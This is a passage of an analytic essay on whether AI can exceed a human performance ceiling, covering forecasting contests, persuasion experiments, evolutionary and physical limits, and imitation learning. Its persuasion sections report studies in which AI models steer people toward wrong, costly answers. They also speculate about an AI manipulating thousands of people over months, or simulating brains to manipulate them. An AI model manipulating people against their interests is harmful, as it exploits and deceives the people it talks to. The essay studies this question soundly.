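| Market at 50% | 50% | 50% and 50% | 0.25 |
| 56 | 54% | 64% and 36% | 0.23 |
| 65 | 56% | 67% and 33% | 0.22 |
| 85 | 62% | 74% and 26% | 0.19 |

Even the weakest of the three AIs could sort questions that seemed to have even odds into groups where the event was nearly twice as likely to happen as not, or the reverse. Narayanan and Kapoor leave open whether that counts as "meaningfully" outperforming people.

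The estimates are very rough, as Alexander says. He guessed some of the scores, relied partly on AI for the arithmetic, and took the figures for specialised AI forecasters from someone at FutureSearch, which sells such a forecaster. Samotsvety's score of 50 comes from its own account of its record, and a reviewer suggested that 40 would be more realistic. Using 40 lowers the second anchor from 65 to 45. Following the steps of the third anchor literally gives 95 if Samotsvety scores 50, and 55 if it scores 40.

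Even with better arithmetic, the size of an earlier improvement wouldn't tell us how much improvement remains. A runner who has taken a second off a record may be able to take off another, or may be at the limit. The anchors show what moderate headroom would look like, but they aren't evidence that it exists. Alexander gives odds of about 70 to 30 that AI will go far beyond the best people, which leaves a substantial chance that Reeves is right.

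### A plateau or a continued rise

We would expect parity between AI and the best human forecasters if people were at the ceiling, but also if AI were passing the human level as it improved. Chess programs were briefly about as good as the world champion before surpassing him.

If two forecasters are equally accurate on average but sometimes disagree, neither is perfect, because the average of their forecasts is more accurate than either. On a question where their forecasts differ by d, averaging lowers the Brier score by d²/4 compared with the mean of their two scores. If one forecasts 60% and the other 80%, the improvement is 0.2²/4 = 0.01.

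The spread of scores in the spring contest suggests that the professionals' and bots' forecasts typically differed about as much as 50% and 60%. Averaging the two would then improve the Brier score by only about 0.0025. This shows a little room for improvement, but there could be far more if both teams overlooked the same things.

To find out whether AI forecasting has reached a plateau, one would have to compare several generations of AI with current professionals on new questions. If each generation did better than the last on other difficult tasks but stayed within a point or two of the professionals at forecasting, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor. The evidence would be stronger if systems with different designs and information sources got almost the same scores, and if none of them could consistently beat market prices. If the bots' lead over the professionals grew each season,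 and newer bots kept beating older ones, people must have been well below the ceiling.

The evidence so far comes from only two close contests. The bots' score rose by about one point between the spring and the summer, but chance could easily explain a change of that size. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI systems could surpass its professionals by mid-2027. But that projection extends the recent trend, which can't show whether there is a ceiling until progress starts to slow.

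Metaculus also says its test will always be able to measure further improvement, because its questions can always get harder. But a question can be hard because it takes more skill to answer or because the outcome is closer to a coin toss. Questions that take more skill would help to distinguish a superhuman forecaster from an excellent one. Questions with less predictable outcomes would make everyone's scores worse and more alike, which could easily look like a plateau.

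Telling the Future notes that top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. If professionals do this more, they may keep up with the bots because both rely on the same AI systems. A lasting tie would then be poor evidence that people had been near the ceiling on their own, so a good test would also need some professionals who work without AI.

The answer may also depend on the type of question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts there thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions and were preparing a new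 test. If they are right, AI's scores on conditional questions can't yet show whether people are near the ceiling.

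## Are skilled human persuaders near the limit of persuasion?

Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at persuading others to act against their self-interest. AI has since beaten expert persuaders at changing opinions in typed conversations and at raising small donations. Neither result settles whether the prediction is right, because participants had almost nothing to lose.

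People give up nothing when they change an opinion in a survey, and they may feel they have learned something, but they have a good reason to refuse a stranger who asks for their bank password. Narayanan and Kapoor think people often underrate this difference. They criticise an earlier study of dangerous capabilities in which some tests only asked people whether they believed a claim, and others asked them to give a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity anyway, so such tests are weak evidence of whether an AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

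A proper test would have persuaders try to get people to do something that leaves them worse off by standards they held before the conversation. Otherwise, one could always say that anyone who agreed must have wanted to. For example, researchers could give people £50 and have persuaders try to get them to swap it for a lottery ticket worth £5 on average, with the odds stated plainly and none of the money going to charity. The human persuaders would need to be experienced salespeople, working in teams with their usual scripts. An ethics committee might allow this with £50 but not with someone's savings, so experiments may never test the cases that matter most.

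Narayanan and Kapoor also don't say how much to allow for human persuaders' limited patience. If an AI succeeded only because it kept trying for weeks after any salesperson would have given up, it isn't clear whether their prediction would be wrong.

### Debaters and canvassers against AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people chatted online with a human persuader or a leading AI model, without being told which. In the first three, the persuader argued for one of ten positions on British policy. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, and a control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

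The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, debaters from world championships, and 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations. The experts could research their issues in advance and compete for bonuses of £1,000.

In the first two experiments, the AI moved opinions about 14 points further than the control conversation did, and the debaters moved them 6 points less than the AI. In the third, the AI moved opinions by 12.8 points and the canvassers by 6.9. The human persuaders' approach made little difference. They were still 6 points behind the AI when they relied more on stories, shared values or careful listening than on facts.

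People within each group were also about equally persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that, after accounting for chance, persuaders in the same group typically differed by only 0.7 points. A debater who beat the debaters' average by three times that much would have moved opinions by about 10 points, still well short of the AI. Without the AI for comparison, this similarity might have suggested that skilled people had reached the limit of the task.

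### How much of the lead was speed

The second experiment tested two ways of closing the gap. Some debaters got a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, review their own results and see what the AI would have said at key moments. Separately, the researchers limited the AI's messages to roughly the length and pace of a debater's.

| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before each message | Effect compared with the unrestricted AI |
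|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | – |
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | −6.0 points |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | −4.1 points |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 seconds | −4.2 points |

When limited to human speed, the AI was no more persuasive than a coached debater, and it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of about 37. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far they moved opinions. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference between people and AI. This correlation can't prove that the claims persuaded people, but the number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of words did.

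Narayanan and Kapoor consider speed a human-specific limit that matters in few real tasks. It mattered a great deal in this task, an ordinary typed conversation. The AI's advantage may depend on typing, though, and none of these experiments tested speech. The debaters produced about 34 words a minute, while people speak at around 150, and an AI on the telephone can't usefully talk faster than its listener can follow.

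The rules also slowed people down. Nobody could paste text, a restriction meant to keep out AI-written messages, and the human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A campaign office with several staff and a file of prepared answers could send longer messages much faster. Such an office resembles the team with simple tools in Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. The experiments show that trained individuals who type every message from scratch are well below the ceiling, but not how well such a team would perform.

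### From opinions to actions

Success at changing opinions may be a poor predictor of success at changing behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 13 percentage points in one experiment and 20 in another. But the combinations of model and instructions that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05. Presenting facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures.

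The AI changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the cause, and behaviour mainly among people who did. Getting a supporter to sign a petition is very different from getting someone to act against their interests. The AI also had little effect on a more tedious task, in which participants could click up to 100 times to raise money for the organisation behind the petition. They clicked only 2.3 more times on average, and that result depended partly on a single petition. No human persuaders took part, so these results don't show how close people are to the limit of persuasion.

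The fourth experiment in Hackenburg and colleagues' contest with experts did compare how well AI and people could influence an action, in this case donating to charity. Eighteen canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the AI's lead of about 15 pence is clear.

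Donating costs the donor money, so it goes against self-interest in the narrowest sense. But most people also want children to be safe and fed, and the AI's instructions were to explain what a small donation achieves. Someone who gives more after learning that their money does more good than they thought is acting on their own values. The result shows that professional fundraisers are far from the limit of persuasion when they ask for small sums by text, but it doesn't contradict the prediction about self-interest.

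*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, a 2026 study, used a larger sum and found a different result. Participants decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. Neither kind of advice changed how people divided the money. However, the groups had only about 150 people each, so the study could have missed a small effect, and the human advisers were not trained fundraisers.

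A quiz experiment comes closer to a real conflict of interest. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to two-option questions. A persuader, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to steer them to an answer that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The human persuaders earned money when they succeeded.

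| Persuader's aim | Followed Claude | Followed a person |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |

The quiz takers lost money when they followed bad advice, and they followed it more often when it came from Claude. Some would have chosen the wrong answer anyway, so neither figure in the last row measures the persuader's influence alone. The human persuaders were ordinary participants, and the stakes were small. The quiz takers also thought the wrong answer was right, so they never knowingly chose to lose money. This is modest evidence against the prediction if it covers acts that people would refuse if they understood them, as is the case in most fraud. The quiz doesn't test a prediction limited to acts whose consequences people understand.

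### Whether the gains are flattening

AI persuasion seemed close to a plateau in 2024. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) tested messages by 24 models on 25,982 people and found that the leading models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. The larger models' advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, so there would be little left to gain once every message did both.

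Part of that plateau came from the format. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that a conversation changed opinions 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message by the same model. The study included 76,977 participants and 19 models, which was enough to also measure what made one AI more persuasive than another.

| Change to the AI | Added effect on opinions |
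|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in initial training | 1.6 points |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 points |
| Choosing the most promising of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 points |
| The same method with leading companies' models | 0.6 points |
| Instructions to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Information about the person | 0.4 points |

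Larger models are still more persuasive, but the gain is only 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computation, so an extra 5 points would take about 1,400 times as much. Size made no reliable difference among models that companies had trained in their own ways. The gap between the two versions of GPT-4o shows that training could still make models more persuasive in 2025.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the best combination of everything they tried would move opinions by 15.9 points. The AI models in the later contest with experts, most of them newer, moved opinions by about 14 points on average. These results suggest a plateau, but the comparison is rough because the two studies used different issues and the later one didn't combine every technique.

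Some of the flattening probably comes from how fast people can read. In the contest with experts, raising the number of claims from 12 to 37 added about 4 points. If tripling the number again added another 4, the AI would need to make about 110 claims. It already sent about 1,800 words in a typical 14-minute conversation, which take seven or eight minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Three times as many words would take over 20 minutes. A better model can't make people read faster, but it might write something more convincing in the same number of words.

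Choosing among draft replies was an attempt to do that, but it helped the leading models only slightly. They may already have been saying nearly the best thing possible. But Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' drafts may have been too alike for choosing among them to help much, in which case the limit was in the models.

### What could limit any persuader

For a perfectly rational listener, prior beliefs set a ceiling that one can calculate. Suppose an investor knows that 30% of the schemes a broker sells are sound, and buys only if the chance that a scheme is sound is at least 50%. The investor also knows the rule the broker uses to choose what to recommend. If the broker recommends every sound scheme and an equal number of unsound ones, half of the recommended schemes are sound, so the investor buys them all. These make up 60% of the schemes. If the broker recommended any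 more unsound ones, the investor would stop following the recommendations. No broker, however intelligent, could sell more than

0.30 / 0.50 = 60%.

If only 1% of schemes were sound, the ceiling would be 2%. Under these assumptions, a persuader can sometimes get someone to act against their interests, but hardly ever if the person starts out nearly certain that the act is a mistake. The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published the general theory in 2011.

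Real listeners are easier to mislead than perfectly rational ones. In the contest with experts, whether participants thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false. The ceiling on persuasion is therefore higher for real listeners, and it depends on how well they can check what they hear. It is probably lowest when someone understands an offer and doesn't want it, because the persuader then gets no help from false beliefs about the offer.

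AI Impacts suggests that persuasion may also be limited because people are too unpredictable to steer. A superintelligence might try to manipulate someone by simulating their brain, testing many messages on the simulation and sending the one that worked best. If chaos in the brain makes such a simulation impossible, the best guide may be the rules of thumb people already use to understand each other. AI Impacts therefore thinks the ceiling on manipulation could be fairly low. It suggests checking this against the most effective brainwashing people have achieved, but hasn't done so.

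The small gains from personal information and from choosing among draft replies fit this view, since both methods try to predict how a particular person will react. But a persuader can adjust to each reply in a conversation without predicting someone's exact thoughts, much as a person balancing a broom corrects each tilt. AI Impacts also accepts in *Chaos in Humans* (2023) that some human behaviour is predictable long in advance. Some of the most predictable behaviour is also the hardest to change. We can be confident that hardly anyone will give their house to a stranger next week, because people so strongly want to keep their homes.

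In practice, limited attention may matter more than any of this. The experimenters paid their participants, and few people would otherwise spend 15 minutes arguing about policy with a chatbot. If one person in fifty did, a 14-point effect on those people would move average opinion by less than 0.3 points.

People often expect tailoring, broad knowledge and patience to give machines an advantage. So far tailoring has added less than half a point. Broad knowledge helped the AI make many claims quickly, but gave it no lead over coached debaters at their own pace. These experiments couldn't test patience, because conversations ended after at most ten turns. Some fraudsters keep up a friendship for months before asking for money. An AI could do this with thousands of people at once, so it could do far more harm than a human fraudster even if no single message were more convincing.

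### What lasts

Most of the measured change in opinion faded. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants in their contest again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments re-rated their opinions, five to ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The table shows results from their experiments and the petition study. Its opinion figures cover all the human persuaders, including the untrained ones.

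| Outcome | Effect of AI | Effect of human persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion straight after the conversation | 12.9 points | 7.3 points |
| Opinion 5 to 10 months later | 1.9 points | 0.4 points |
| Donation from a £1 bonus | 21.3 pence | 6.6 pence |
| Donation from a new £1 bonus about 4.5 months later | None detected | None detected |
| Signing a petition | 13 to 20 percentage points | Not tested |
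| Knowingly accepting a serious loss | Not tested | Not tested |

The AI's lead over people in lasting opinion change was only 1.5 points, but it may be real, since chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. A single conversation is a poor model of how people use AI, because many talk to the same system every day. Repeated conversations might renew the effect each time it fades, or people might learn to discount what the AI tells them. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, people became less willing to follow Claude as the questions went on, but their willingness to follow a human persuader did not decline.

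## Is there a general reason to expect a ceiling near the human level?

No general argument shows that ceilings lie near the human level. What people can do depends on how brains evolved and how much energy they use, while most ceilings depend on the rules of a task or the information available. Human performance can still be close to the ceiling on particular tasks, and machines that learn from people may stop improving near the human level even when the ceiling is much higher.

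### Why evolution stopped where it did

It would be a coincidence if evolution had stopped improving the human brain just as it reached the best possible performance. Natural selection favours a better brain only while its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Suppose each extra unit of brain halves the mistakes an animal makes in finding food, from 40 in a hundred attempts to 20, then 10, then 5. If a unit uses as much food as the animal loses through eight mistakes, the first two units are worth having, but the third isn't, because it prevents only five. The animal will go on making 10 mistakes in a hundred attempts, although fewer are possible.

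The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. Machines don't have these constraints, so their designers can keep adding to them long after evolution would have stopped enlarging the brain.

Random mutations also keep people below the best that evolution could achieve. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* explains that each generation brings new harmful mutations, which natural selection removes only gradually. Even the cleverest people presumably carry some that make them slightly less intelligent. But the paper cautions that this doesn't mean improvement is easy. Breaking a random part of a machine often makes it worse, but adding a random part seldom makes it better.

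The coincidence argument shows that people are probably below the ceiling, but not how far below. In the example, a perfect forager would avoid only 10 more mistakes in a hundred. The argument also assumes that the human level and the ceiling are unrelated, which isn't always true. People practise many tasks until they stop improving, and they design others, such as noughts and crosses, to be easy for people. The argument is most convincing for skills like algebra, which arose too recently for evolution to have shaped the brain for them.

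The spread of human scores is a rough check on whether people are near a ceiling. If many were, their scores would bunch together, as they do in noughts and crosses. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100, according to AI Impacts. Most entrants were clearly far from the ceiling. But bunched scores don't prove that people are near it. The debaters in the persuasion experiments were almost equally persuasive, and an AI still did much better.

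### How much computation physics allows

Physics allows far more computation than a brain appears to do. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this comes to

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

A brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second. At Landauer's limit, that much power could erase

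20 / (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

A brain has very roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If each passes on one signal a second, the brain handles 10¹⁴ signals a second, about 70 million times fewer than the bits it could erase with the same power. One signal may be equivalent to many bit operations, so the real gap is probably smaller, but even at a thousand operations per signal it would be a factor of 70,000.

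A machine can use more power than the brain's 20 watts. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains. Chalmers thinks human processing is unlikely to be anywhere near the limits of physics.

This argument is about the amount of computation, and more computation improves performance only where a lack of it is the constraint. A computer at Landauer's limit would still draw at noughts and crosses against perfect play and guess half of all coin tosses wrong. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) list physical limits that apply to every machine, including Landauer's and the speed of light. They point out that we can rarely work out from such limits whether a particular ability is possible.

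### Extending a method that works

Chalmers gives another reason to expect machines to surpass people. He calls a method of creating intelligence "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012). If engineers reach the human level by an extendible method, they should soon be able to exceed it.

Some methods of producing human-level intelligence can't be extended to produce greater intelligence. Chalmers gives the example of biological reproduction, which produces human-level intelligence all the time, though better sex wouldn't produce cleverer babies. The New Atlantis reports that in a talk he also said brain emulation can't be extended in this way.

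Ordinary software is a better candidate for an extendible method. LessWrong's *Extensibility argument for greater than human intelligence* says that all known software seems improvable. A program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly is an exception, but only because perfect play can't be improved. Training larger language models on more text has also been extendible so far. The formula for how their prediction errors fall with size has no term for human performance, and the models passed people at predicting text with no sign of a barrier at the human level.

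The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that improvements might keep shrinking. If they add 10 points, then 5, then 2.5 and so on, the total gain never exceeds 20. Chalmers replied that a small extension is enough to pass the human level. His separate argument for far greater intelligence assumes that each step adds at least some fixed amount.

Whether a small extension is enough depends on where the machine starts. Chalmers counts a machine as human-level if it is as intelligent as an average person, but it must pass the most intelligent person to exceed the human range. McDermott's shrinking improvements will eventually carry the machine past that person if the gap between average and most intelligent is 15 points, but not if it is 25. The argument therefore needs evidence about how wide the human range is and whether progress slows within it.

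### Intelligence as a ratio

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests of machine reasoning, argued in March 2026 that intelligence has a natural limit. He regards it as a conversion ratio, roughly how efficiently an agent turns information into skill. On this view, improving intelligence is more like "making the ball rounder" than building a taller tower, and further polishing hardly matters once a ball is nearly round.

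A guessing game shows how such a limit can arise. Suppose a detective must identify one of 1,000 suspects by asking only yes-or-no questions. Nine questions have only 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers, so not even a superintelligence could guarantee success with fewer than ten. A person can match that by ruling out about half the remaining suspects with each question, while someone who asks about the suspects one by one might need 999.

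In theory, an optimum of this kind exists for learning in general. Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI, an imaginary agent that considers every program that could be producing what it observes. It gives more weight to shorter programs, discards those its observations rule out, and chooses the action with the best expected result. No other agent does better on average across all the worlds a computer could simulate, weighted in the same way. But no computer can run AIXI, and nobody has worked out how close people come to it.

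Researchers have measured the ratio on some narrower tasks, and it varies. People use about half of the available evidence to detect simple patterns in visual noise, but only about a tenth to recognise letters. Chollet says individuals aren't quite at the optimum, but for letters, at least, they are still far from it.

Muehlhauser similarly defines intelligence as an agent's power to achieve its goals divided by the resources it uses. A limit on this kind of ratio is also not a limit on results. A car engine may be as efficient as physics allows, but the car will still go further on a bigger tank of fuel. Two learners with the same ratio can likewise reach very different levels of skill if one has seen a thousand times as many examples.

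Chollet accepts that machines have faster processing, perfect recall and unlimited working memory, but replies that people can get most of these benefits from notebooks, computers and other tools. Such tools help people look up a fact or do a long calculation, but they help less when a pattern is spread thinly over a huge amount of data, because a person has to notice the pattern before knowing what to look up. Eye specialists had plenty of retinal photographs, yet they didn't know that a patient's sex could be identified from them until a neural network did it.

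### People with tools

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor also object to comparing machines with people who have no tools. Modern humans differ little biologically from their distant ancestors but can do far more because they have better knowledge and technology. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who use AI.

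Letting people use tools is reasonable, but the result depends heavily on which ones. If people can use the AI they are competing against, they can always match it by copying its answers. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that in chess the human member of such a team can hardly do better than defer to the machine. The team's score then doesn't measure how near people are to the ceiling.

Genewein and colleagues give an extreme example of this problem, in which people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it to do the task. They therefore compare machines with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. They also consider counting a machine as superintelligent if adding a large group of people to it makes virtually no difference to the results. That test would show whether people still contribute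 anything, which is what matters most to someone deciding whether to keep them on the team.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think games are a misleading guide because they reward speed. But engines beat the best chess players in slow games too, and speed also mattered outside games, in typed persuasion.

The two expect the capabilities of AI to keep increasing indefinitely, and predict a ceiling near the human level only for tasks such as forecasting and persuasion. They also expect a limit on how fast AI can gain new scientific and social knowledge, because learning whether a drug or an economic policy works requires experiments on people, which take time even if a machine designs them perfectly.

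In 2022, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman wrote that they expected machines to have a large advantage on short tasks with clear feedback but little advantage in long-term strategy, such as running a company or a country. The further ahead someone plans, the more the outcome depends on events nobody can foresee, so extra calculation helps less. Human leaders could also use AI for the short tasks and keep the strategy for themselves.

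A simple calculation shows when this is right. If a plan succeeds only when every step does, and each step has a 99% chance of success, a ten-step plan will work about 90% of the time. At 99.9% per step, a hundred-step plan will work about as often. So if steps fail because the planner overlooked something, a planner that is slightly more accurate at each step can plan ten times as far ahead. If they fail because of bad luck, no planner can do this, though a good one can still adjust the plan as events unfold. Most real strategies fail for both reasons, and it is hard to tell from the outcome which mattered more.

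### How long machines took to cross the human range

If there were a general ceiling near the human level, machines' progress should slow as they approached it. AI Impacts has collected figures on how long machines took to move through the range of human ability on several tasks. The table also includes its figures for English draughts, or checkers (AI Impacts 2020), and for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs.

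| Task | Part of the human range | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 50 years |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 years |
| English draughts | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft (a video game) | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
| Diabetic retinopathy | Just below expert to expert | About 10 years |
| ImageNet photographs | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

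Chess and Go show no sign of a barrier at the top of the human range. Chess programs took roughly forty years to go from a rating of 1300 to the world champion's level of about 2800, an average of 37 or 38 points a year. In 2020, long after engines had passed the champion, Stockfish gained 130 points in one release, equal to about three and a half years of progress at that rate, though ratings among engines aren't strictly comparable with ratings among people. In Go, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) counts three further years of progress between the first superhuman program and the best one in 2020.

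Image recognition programs didn't stop improving at the human level either. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) finds that programs took over 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person and three more to reach that of a trained one. They kept improving for the remaining five years the study covers, although flaws in the labels used for scoring make the later gains harder to interpret.

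Diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, is the best candidate for a task where progress slowed near the human level. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, automated systems started just below expert level and still needed about ten years to reach it. But the correct diagnosis in these studies usually came from combining several experts' opinions. A system that saw signs of disease the experts had missed would be marked wrong, so the studies could hardly have shown a machine performing far better than the experts.

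Scores on MNIST, a test of reading handwritten digits, leveled off. *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) reports that the best error rate fell from 0.7–0.8% in 1998 to about 0.4% within five years, but took roughly another fifteen to reach 0.21%. It suggested that deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, might be close to its limits and that these might "easily be human-level". But progress slowed because there were almost no errors left to eliminate: 0.21% is 21 mistakes on the test's 10,000 digits. Deep learning has since outperformed people by a wide margin on harder tasks.

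Slow progress through the human range can look like a ceiling. At 37 or 38 points a year, a chess program would have needed eight years to get from a strong grandmaster's rating of 2500 to the champion's 2800. Someone who watched it win some games against grandmasters and lose others each year might well have concluded that better chess was impossible.

AI Impacts acknowledges that most of its examples are board games and that other skills may behave differently. It also doesn't estimate how far above human level performance could go. But its figures show that the human range can be wide, so Chalmers's step from the average person to beyond the best one may not be small.

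### Why a model that copies people can stall

Most language models begin by learning to imitate human writing, and imitation can stop a model near the human level even when the task allows better performance. Zhang and colleagues prove a simple version of this. If a model copies a group of equally represented experts exactly, including how often each makes each mistake, its average result is the average of theirs, so it can't beat the best of them.

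A model that imitates people can do better than them by always giving its most probable answer. Suppose 101 players face the same choice between two moves, and each independently picks the right one 60% of the time. A model that picks each move as often as they do will also be right 60% of the time. One that always picks the more popular move will be right whenever most of the players are, which is about 98% of the time.

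Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess. They trained three models on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. The first two models reached about 1500, well above the players they had learned from, but the third didn't surpass the players in its training games. This is probably because stronger players vary less in their moves, which leaves fewer individual mistakes to average out. The researchers found less variety in the stronger group's games, although they could measure it only in positions that came up often.

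Other programs play chess at more than twice the rating of 1500 that these three results, taken alone, could suggest is the ceiling. The models had reached the limit of what averaging could extract from those games. Zhang and colleagues also stress that a model's ability to average out errors is no evidence that it can find solutions that human experts could not.

Averaging can still make a model much more accurate than its sources, even if each source knows little, as long as the sources make different mistakes. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* describes an experiment in which each of 100 simulated experts knew only 20% of a set of invented facts. A model trained on what they wrote answered over 80% of questions correctly. About 20 experts agreed on each right answer, while the wrong answers were scattered. Real experts often share misconceptions because they read the same textbooks, so averaging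 would correct fewer of their mistakes.

Genewein and colleagues describe a deeper limit, which they call the abstraction barrier. They imagine training a modern AI model on as much text as models use today, but with that text containing only the scientific knowledge people had before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model would arrive at general relativity, because it would lack ideas such as calculus and universal gravitation. On this view, a model that learns from human writing learns people's concepts and may be unable to form new ones. If so, letting it observe the world and run its own experiments might overcome the limit, and its progress would then depend on how long those take.

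### Learning from results

Programs can also exceed human performance by learning from results. In self-play, a program such as AlphaZero uses its neural network to suggest promising moves, then searches ahead from them. The search usually finds better moves than the network first suggested. The program then trains the network to suggest those better moves immediately, so the next search has a better starting point. This process uses no human games, so progress needn't slow at the human level.

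Language models can learn in a similar way from tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming. Suppose a model solves a certain problem only once in a hundred attempts. In 200 attempts, it has a chance of

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

of solving the problem at least once. If training then makes the successful approach more likely, the model may soon be able to try harder problems. A model with no chance of success learns nothing from this method, so it needs problems only slightly beyond its current ability.

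Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that a model repeatedly trained on its own output without a reliable check plateaus and eventually gets worse. They regard the lack of good automatic checks for general intelligence as a major obstacle to progress beyond the human level. If people have to judge a model's essays or business plans, the model can learn to satisfy them, but it won't be rewarded for improvements they can't recognise. We should therefore expect machines to stall near the human level more often on tasks that only people can mark, wherever the ceiling is.

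### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is open-ended, and computers can check many of its answers. It has recently produced some of the clearest evidence that machines can go beyond what people have achieved, along with many claims that it is still too early to accept.

Some results are easy to check. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best previous method of that kind, from 1969, needed 49. Anyone can confirm this by working through the algebra. In 2026 an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years. The conjecture says that if a function is built from polynomials, and a certain quantity calculated from its rates of change is the same non-zero number everywhere, then the function never sends two different points to the same place. Checking a counterexample means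 calculating that quantity and confirming that the function sends two different points to the same place.

Longer proofs are harder to trust. One solution is to write them in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Someone still has to check that the Lean statement means the same as the original problem, because a valid proof of a different statement doesn't solve it. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean. OpenAI says the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

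Genewein and colleagues list several other claims without vouching for them. One is a proof from OpenAI that the equations of fluid flow can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. Others are possible refutations of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long computers need to solve certain puzzles, and a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the speed of quantum computers. These claims are poor evidence about what machines can do until specialists have checked them.

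The checked results don't prove that machines are better than people at all of mathematics. Companies are more likely to publicise successes than failures, and people may not have worked very hard on some of the problems. But many mathematicians had attempted the Jacobian conjecture, and something other than the ceiling of the task or a chess player's time limit held them back.

Mathematics suits machines better than forecasting or long-term strategy does. Whether a proof is valid doesn't depend on luck, and a model can attempt thousands of proofs without waiting for events in the world. Machines' success in mathematics is strong evidence that not every mental task has a ceiling near the human level, but it is little help in estimating how much of a forecaster's remaining error is due to chance.

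## If machines could exceed people only slightly, would it matter?

A slight advantage would often matter, because a small difference in scores can produce a large difference in results. Even a machine that only matches people's scores may be much faster and cheaper.

### Small leads that compound

Suppose a job takes 100 steps and a mistake in any of them ruins it. A worker who gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 37% of such jobs (0.99¹⁰⁰). A worker who gets each step right 99.9% of the time will finish 90%. On a test of single steps, their scores would differ by only 0.9 percentage points.

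The second worker does so much better because they fail only a tenth as many steps. If nobody could have prevented nine in ten of the first worker's failed steps, the best possible worker would get 99.1% of steps right and finish only 40% of the jobs. The value of one point of headroom therefore depends on how much of the remaining error it makes up, and is close to zero when that share is small.

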